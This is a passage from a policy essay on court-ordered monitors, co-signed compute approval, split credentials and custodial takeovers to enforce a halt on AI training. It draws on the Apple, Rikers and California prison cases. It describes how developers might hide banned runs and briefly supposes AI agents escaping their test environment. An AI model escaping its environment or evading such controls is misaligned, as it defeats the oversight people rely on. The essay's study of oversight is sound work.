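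The agency took every power but soon gave most of them back. Later in 2008 it appointed new boards, left daily business to them and the executives, and kept certain major decisions for itself. That arrangement is close to a monitor with authority to stop a short list of actions. If a custodian is likely to adopt such an arrangement anyway, a court might save a good deal of trouble by ordering it from the start.

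The conservatorship does have one clear advantage over most monitorships in its durability, which is useful for a halt, though frustrating for shareholders. It survived four presidents, partly because nobody could agree on how to end it, while prosecutors have released companies from monitors after a single change of administration.

### Apple's fight with its e-books monitor

Apple's case is the best-documented example of a rich technology company resisting a monitor. Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices, and in October 2013 she appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to review the company's antitrust policies and training. Within six days he asked to interview Apple's directors. Apple replied that it had 90 days to write the new policies before he could assess them.

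Bromwich proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, including a 15% administrative fee. According to Fortune's *Never get between an Apple antitrust monitor and his per diem* (2013), Apple offered $800 an hour plus its standard meal allowances of $15 for breakfast, $25 for lunch and $30 for dinner. Bromwich told Apple that he worked for the court and that Apple could not decide his fees. Cote noted that lawyers at Apple's own law firm charged an average of $980 an hour, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge rebukes Apple for its conduct to court-appointed monitor*. Mediation brought Bromwich's rate down to $1,000 an hour.

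Apple could easily afford Bromwich. If he had kept billing at the pace of his first two weeks, he would have cost about $3.6 million a year, less than Apple earned in an average hour. An hour of its lawyers' time, at their average rate, cost about as much as Apple saved on four hours of Bromwich's time at the lower rate.

The Second Circuit accepted that Apple's real grievance was not money. The order let the plaintiffs approve a fee that Apple had to pay, and an hourly rate gave Bromwich a reason to find more work. Apple could either put up with his conduct or make complaints that threatened his income. The judges called this "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances". A halt order could avoid most of these problems by having the judge set the fee before the monitor starts.

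Access caused more trouble than fees. Bromwich wrote directly to Apple's chief executive and directors and urged them to deal with him without their outside lawyers. The judges disapproved of this, and Cote confirmed that employees could have a lawyer present at interviews. The Daily Journal reports that, a year into the job, Bromwich described a more constructive relationship but said Apple still rejected or ignored some requests and limited his team's attendance at training sessions.

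In May 2015 the Second Circuit refused to remove Bromwich but held him to a narrow reading of his job, which the government had already accepted. He could judge whether Apple's policies and training were suitable and whether Apple had explained them to staff, but not investigate whether staff were obeying the law. He could demand documents and interviews only on the permitted subjects.

That limit would make a halt monitor useless, because a developer could have a written policy against large training runs while its engineers were conducting one. The monitor's whole job is to find such a run, so the order should expressly authorise it, from the first day, to investigate compliance using any record that might show a breach.

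Judge Jesse Furman, who agreed with the result, blamed Apple for much of the conflict. The order gave the company ten days to raise an objection with the plaintiffs, after which it could take the objection to Cote. Apple mostly let its complaints accumulate instead. Under a halt, the company should have a day or two to object, and the monitor's access should continue while the judge decides.

In the order that let Bromwich's term as monitor expire after two years, the judge wrote that Apple had adopted the vast majority of his recommendations and completely rebuilt its antitrust programme (Cote, 2015, *United States of America v. Apple, Inc. et al*). A monitor can apparently get a hostile company to rewrite its policies. It is unknown whether Bromwich could have caught Apple hiding something, because he was not allowed to look for it.

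### What each outsider can read, attend, forbid and change

The table compares Bromwich's powers with those of a custodian and of a monitor strict enough to secure a halt.

| | Apple's monitor | A strict halt monitor | A custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Documents on antitrust policy and training | Computing logs, code, training data, staff messages, supplier contracts | Everything, usually including legal advice |
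| Attend | Interviews, with the company's lawyers present; some training sessions | Research and planning meetings; any site, without notice | Any meeting, and can call one |
| Forbid | Nothing | Large computing jobs and the few other actions on a fixed list | Anything |
| Change | Nothing; he recommended | Nothing; the judge can widen the checks | Staff, budgets, products and strategy |

A halt monitor is much closer to the custodian in the first two rows than to Bromwich, because a company can hide a forbidden project almost anywhere. Engineers might label a training run as a customer's job, describe it only in private messages, or pay for the chips through a supplier's invoice. A monitor who cannot read one of these records has to trust the company about it.

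Confidentiality is a weak argument for preferring a monitor to a takeover, because the worries companies already have about embedded evaluators and trade secrets apply almost equally to both. Apple objected to a monitor who wanted to "crawl into a company", and a halt monitor would need much deeper access.

Unlike a full takeover, a monitor leaves the company's managers in control of prices, hiring, lawsuits and the design of phone apps. They can also choose which safety research to do, as long as it stays within the limits of the halt.

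What chatbots say about politics is a decision especially worth leaving with the company. In a full takeover, a custodian who answers to the government would control what the company's chatbots tell hundreds of millions of people about politics, including about that government. The custodian would also control models that can break into computer networks. A monitor can read the instructions that shape a chatbot's answers but has no power to rewrite them.

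The authority to stop work can gradually turn into management, though. If every experiment above a modest size needs the monitor's approval, researchers will start designing experiments they expect the monitor to like, and the monitor will in effect be choosing the company's research. A monitor who turns down a third of the company's safety experiments is helping to run its laboratory. The order can reduce this problem by requiring the monitor to justify each refusal in writing, based only on the terms of the halt.

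## Moving from monitoring to takeover when a halt is broken

A monitor without stop authority can report a banned training run, but the run will continue until the company or a court ends it. American courts follow a standard sequence after such a report.

### From the monitor's report to contempt

The monitor first tells the company about the breach, and the company gets a chance to explain or correct it. If that fails, the government or the plaintiffs ask the judge to hold the company in contempt. They must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the company broke a clear order, and must also show that it did not make a diligent effort to comply. The judge can then fine the company until it obeys and, if fines don't work, appoint a receiver. Bank supervisors escalate in similar steps, but they can take most of them without asking a court first.

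A chance to correct a violation suits an ongoing failure better than a single forbidden act. *Opinion and Order Regarding Appointment of a Nunez Remediation Manager* (Swain, 2025) gives an example from New York City's jails, where federal judge Laura Taylor Swain oversees reform. In 2022, lawyers for detainees asked her to hold the city in contempt because the jails had no reliable way to track how long people waited at intake. By the time she ruled in March 2023, the city had taken substantial steps to fix this, and she declined to find contempt. That was sensible for intake records, but a developer that stopped a banned training run only when the contempt motion arrived would still have a partly trained model. A halt order should therefore specify that stopping late does not cure the breach.

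Fining a developer for a finished training run may also require a jury trial. In *International Union, United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a Virginia judge had imposed $52 million in fines on a union for breaking an order during a strike. The Supreme Court held that the fines were criminal penalties, so the union had a right to a jury trial. A judge could probably avoid this by fining the developer for each day it keeps the model, because the developer could end the fines by deleting it. A fine that started at $1 million and doubled daily would total about $1 billion after ten days. The monitor would still have to confirm the deletion and look for copies.

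### The test for a receiver

Courts treat receivership as a last resort because it takes control from the people who normally have a right to it, and because judges have neither the time nor the training to run institutions. In prison cases, a federal statute also requires judges to choose the least intrusive remedy that will work. Swain used a seven-part test from the 2005 ruling on California's prisons. The table applies that test to the New York jails and to a developer that has broken a halt.

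| What the judge considers | New York's jails | A developer that broke a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Grave and immediate harm | Violence and deaths were worse than in 2015 | Depends on evidence that the model is dangerous |
| Whether milder remedies have failed or would be futile | Nine years of monitoring and repeated orders | Hard to show after one breach |
| Whether more insistence would bring only confrontation and delay | Reform had moved at a "glacial" pace | Easier to show if the company obstructed the monitor |
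| Lack of leaders who could fix the problem in reasonable time | A promising commissioner with too few capable managers | Easy to show if the managers ordered the run |
| Bad faith | Swain made no finding | Easy to show if they disguised it |
| Wasted resources | Plenty of staff, badly deployed | Mostly irrelevant |
| Whether a receiver would be quick and efficient | Probably faster than the city | Likely for large runs, doubtful for small experiments |

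The first two factors count most, and for a halt, the second is the main obstacle. A judge who insisted on trying every milder remedy first could give the company time to finish several models. If the halt is a consent decree, the company could agree in advance that a second unapproved run would show that milder remedies had failed. The judge would not have to accept that, but courts often give weight to similar clauses in loan agreements.

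### Rikers Island

The Nunez case was the sixth class action over violence by staff in New York City's jails, most of which are on Rikers Island. In October 2015 the city settled it and accepted a monitor, Steve Martin, whose team filed more than 50 reports and made over 700 recommendations. When conditions did not improve, the city consented to more court orders in 2020, 2021 and 2022, some of which repeated its earlier promises. Each new agreement probably delayed tougher action.

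In November 2023 the jails opened a special unit for suspected arsonists without telling Martin, who heard about it from an anonymous source the next day. They closed it in less than 24 hours. Swain held the jails in contempt over the episode and later accepted that they had put it right. She could deal with this breach fairly quickly because the duty to notify the monitor was clear and the facts were simple, but the wider failures took much longer.

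| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Motion for contempt and a receiver | November 2023 | |
| Contempt finding on 18 provisions | 27 November 2024 | About a year |
| Decision to appoint an outside manager | 13 May 2025 | 167 days |
| Court names the manager | 27 January 2026 | 259 days |
| Manager files the first yearly plan | 14 July 2026 | 168 days |

The contempt finding took a year even though the city disputed few of the facts and did not deny breaking clear orders. Part of the delay came from a long extension the city requested so that a new commissioner, Lynelle Maginley-Liddie, could shape its response. After the court decided to appoint a manager, the city tried to narrow the manager's role. The court rejected most of those attempts in November 2025, according to the Legal Aid Society, which represents the detainees.

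Swain considered fines but saw no sign that they would work. Taxpayers would have paid them, and the city had already spent $37.2 million in one year on claims against its jails.

The city proposed giving Maginley-Liddie extra powers and protecting her from dismissal by the mayor. It submitted a supporting statement from Gary Raney, the court-ordered compliance director for Miami's jails. A year earlier, the detainees' lawyers had submitted a statement in which Raney said those jails had needed an independent director to reform quickly. Swain praised Maginley-Liddie but wanted a complete outsider, because a mayor can influence an official in many ways besides firing her. An AI company would probably offer its own head of safety for a similar role, and a judge should refuse for the same reason.

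Swain's January order (2026) named Nicholas Deml, who used to run Vermont's prisons, as the Rikers manager. Deml can rewrite policies, discipline and deploy staff, give the commissioner orders, and ask the court to waive laws that get in the way. His authority covers only what he needs to fix the 18 violations, and the commissioner runs everything else. He has at most seven years to fix the jail (Prison Legal News, *Judge Orders Rikers Manager Must Fix Jail in Seven Years Or Less*, 2026).

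The results so far are poor. In the Nunez Independent Monitor's *Status Report* (2026), filed in September, Martin's team wrote that constitutional violations persisted and might in some cases have worsened. Kost (2026), in *Rikers detainees were routinely strip-searched in violation of policy, monitor finds*, reports that by late November at least nine people had died in the jails' custody that year. Martin credited Deml and the newest commissioner, Stanley Richards, with improving cooperation, though. A consultant working for Deml also produced the first reliable census of staff posts in more than a decade, before which the department could not reliably say where all its officers were.

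It is too early to call the takeover a failure. Martin's November report covers only the first half of 2026, before Deml had filed a plan. In the Remediation Management Team's *The Remediation Action Plan* (2026), Deml expects compliance to take years. The city plans to close Rikers by 2032 (Scripps News, *Mamdani sets plan to close NYC's notorious Rikers Island jail*, 2026), but Deml warns that new buildings alone will not solve the problems.

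### California's prison health system

California agreed in 2002 to reform medical care in its prisons. It had not done so by 2005, so a federal judge decided to appoint a receiver, who began work in 2006. When the judge made that decision, one prisoner a week was dying from neglect, according to LAist's *CA officials to ready nation's largest prison healthcare facility*.

In *Brown v. Plata* (2011), the Supreme Court cited reviews that found 66 preventable or possibly preventable deaths in 2006 and 68 in 2007. The count for 2009 was 46. The count therefore showed no improvement in the first two years of the takeover, then fell by about a third. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the fall the receiver caused.

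Some causes of bad care were outside the receiver's control. The prisons held nearly twice as many people as they were designed for, and a separate order from three judges, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2011, forced the state to reduce the number. The receiver also needed the state's money. In 2008 the receiver, Clark Kelso, asked the judge to hold the governor in contempt for not funding an $8 billion building programme. A custodian at an AI developer that loses money could similarly depend on investors who want the halt to end.

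Control has gone back to the state one prison at a time. Correctional News' *California Regains Oversight of Folsom State Prison* describes an early handover in 2015. In *Receiver's Sixty-Second Tri-Annual Report*, Kelso (2026) counts 31 prisons returned, three of which have since closed, and three still under his authority. The California Health Care Facility was the most recent to go back, in March 2026. In the same reporting period, the state's inspector general rated its care inadequate on both measures. Of the other three prisons with final inspection reports in that period, two got adequate ratings and one did not.

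Kelso may have had good reasons for the March handover, but outsiders can question it only because someone else inspects the prisons. A leader of the inspector general's medical unit told legislators, in a hearing published by CalMatters, that the unit dates from 2008, when the receiver asked for permanent independent oversight.

Mental-health care in the same prisons moved to receivership more slowly. A special master had overseen it since the 1990s. Monthly fines for understaffing began in 2023 and had passed $95 million by 2025, according to Independent Voter News' *California Prison Health Care Still Failing*. The state evidently let the fines accumulate. Vacancy rates rose between 2019 and 2024, but most of that period came before the fines, so the rise does not prove that they were useless. The court has now appointed a second receiver, a former head of the federal prison system, as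 Prison Legal News' *Ousted BOP Director Appointed Receiver for CDCR Mental Health Care* reports. According to the *Receiver's First Quarterly Report* (2026), she was still touring the prisons in March to learn each one's problems.

### How far these cases apply to an AI company

A safe jail depends on thousands of officers locking doors, making their rounds and staying at their posts every day. A custodian can order this but still relies on each officer to do it. A halt mainly requires employees to refrain from certain actions, and a custodian who controls the computing system can block the largest of these directly. The prison cases therefore probably understate how quickly a takeover could stop a big training run. They are a better guide to how quickly it could stop small-scale research, which depends on what many people choose to do each day.

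Fines might also work better on a company than on a jail, because they would fall on shareholders who stood to profit from the breach. But an AI developer would be more likely to lose staff after a takeover.

### Four powers short of takeover

A judge could give outsiders narrower powers before replacing the company's management. The mildest is the power to co-sign large computing jobs, which Anthropic could give METR by contract, so that a banned run could be blocked before it began. Engineers might split a run into many small jobs to avoid this check, so the system should add up all the computation that goes into one model. A careless monitor might also approve a banned run, and the company could then cite the monitor's signature in its defense.

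Rosenbacke and colleagues want outside supervisors to have the authority to stop a short list of actions, which would also cover work already under way. The monitor could end a disguised training run or shut down agents that had left their test environment. But someone who stole the monitor's password could use it to cause damage, and an honest mistake could cut off customers. The power should therefore cover only the clusters used for training, and the company should be able to ask the judge to reverse a stop within a day.

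A company's managers could undo a stop if they kept all the credentials, the passwords and cryptographic keys that control the clusters and the model weights. Giving them all to one outsider would create an obvious target for thieves, and that person might be asleep when the company needed to fix a security hole. Cryptographers have a standard solution, which is to split a key into three shares so that any two holders can act together. The company, the monitor and an officer of the court could each hold one. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance per year of losing a share to the same thief, independently of the others. The chance that the thief gets at least two is:

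3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12%

The risk would be higher if all three holders used the same flawed software. The court officer should act only on the judge's written instructions, so that the company cannot talk the officer into helping it bypass the monitor.

Finally, the judge could require the company to replace named executives, as the Commerce Department did with ZTE. This removes the people who ordered the breach and gives their successors a personal reason to obey. But the board may choose someone with the same goals, and staff may remain loyal to the person who left. At Rikers, Martin's team noticed a better attitude as soon as Maginley-Liddie took over in December 2023, but the jails were still dangerous well into her second year.

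### A sample escalation schedule

Suppose the halt order already provides for a second signature and stop authority, and the judge has chosen a standby custodian. Monitoring software then finds a computing job above the limit with no matching approval, so someone has probably bypassed the approval system or mislabelled the job.

| Time since the alert | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | The job pauses unless the company can show an approval | The computing system, automatically |
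| 2 hours | The company and the judge receive notice; the monitor copies the logs, code and partly trained model | Monitor |
| 24 hours | The company explains in writing; the monitor clears the job or reports a suspected breach | Monitor |
| 48 hours | A short hearing on whether the pause continues | Judge |
| Day 4 | A second technical team gives its opinion; if a breach looks likely, the company loses sole control of its credentials | Judge |
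| Day 10 | A contempt hearing; daily fines start if the company keeps the model or withholds records | Judge |
| Day 14 | The executives who approved the run leave their posts | Judge |
| Day 21 | The standby custodian takes over computing and research, but not the rest of the business | Judge |
| Day 60 | The custodian takes over the whole company if it is still obstructing the halt | Judge |

If the company restarts the job or destroys records, the judge should be able to send in the standby custodian within a day.

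The early steps matter most. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100s need about 28 hours to reach the 10²⁴ limit. A pause after 30 minutes would stop them at about 2% of the limit. A run that continued until the hearing at 48 hours would reach 1.7 times the limit, and one that continued for the year it took to reach a contempt finding in Swain would exceed 300 times the limit. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach 18% of the limit in the first half hour, so the largest clusters should pause immediately.

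False alarms would cost little by comparison. Leaving 10,000 H100s idle for 48 hours would waste about $340,000 of their five-year value.

The later dates are ambitious. Judges can hold emergency hearings within a day or two, but a company facing contempt will ask for time to find witnesses, and it will probably appeal. The delay matters less if the job is already paused. At Rikers the violence continued while the lawyers argued, whereas a developer with a paused cluster would have a strong reason to want a quick hearing.

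### How a takeover can fail

A custodian may depend on the same people who caused the problem. *NYC jail reform seemed on track* (Kost, 2026) describes an order that Richards's chief of staff sent to the jails' senior managers on 1 September 2026. It barred them from sharing any "idea, strategy, or work" with Deml, Martin or City Hall before briefing the commissioner, and required them to submit minutes of every conversation with the two oversight teams. The chief of staff suspended the minutes requirement the next day. Martin learned of the order from an anonymous tip and wrote to Swain. A week after receiving his letter, she reminded the jails that both teams had a right to direct access.

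The next month Martin's team found a security memo from July 2023 that had led officers to strip-search detainees far more often than official policy allowed. The memo had circulated for more than three years, and the department told Martin that various leaders had not known about it. Deml had unlimited access and the power to change policy, but could not correct the practice until someone found the memo. A custodian at an AI developer should therefore bring a few outside engineers who can read the computing logs directly, and give staff a way to report problems anonymously, as the people who tipped off Martin did.

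Too many overseers can also weaken a takeover. Deml writes that the mayor's office, the city council, two oversight boards, the courts and the unions all have some say over the jails, but none is responsible for the whole system. A halt order should name one person who must make sure training has stopped.

An appeal can suspend a takeover too. *Federal Judge Seizes Control of Arizona Prison Healthcare* (Brooks, 2026) reports that a federal judge put Arizona's prison health care under a receiver on 20 February 2026, after 14 years of litigation. Prison Legal News reports that the federal appeals court for the western states has since put the receivership on hold. The ban on training should be in a separate order from the appointment of a custodian, so that suspending the appointment does not automatically suspend the ban.

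The most serious danger for a halt is a government that wants the work to continue. At Rikers, federal prosecutors joined the detainees in asking for a takeover, and no part of the government had a use for violent jails, but a more capable AI model could be very useful to an army or an intelligence agency. American governments have often taken over businesses to keep them running, as they did with the coal mines in 1943. President Truman seized steel mills for the same reason in 1952, during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. A custodian who answered to the president could be ordered to restart training in secret, and would already control the chips, the staff and the company's communications.

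The halt order should therefore bind the government as well as the company, and the custodian should answer to the judge. This protection is imperfect because judges often defer to the government when it says national security is at stake. The monitor should also stay after the takeover. Swain kept Martin in place to report on Deml's progress as well as the city's, an arrangement that experts told Kost was nearly unprecedented. At an AI developer, the monitor could keep the second signature on large computing jobs, so the custodian could not start one alone.
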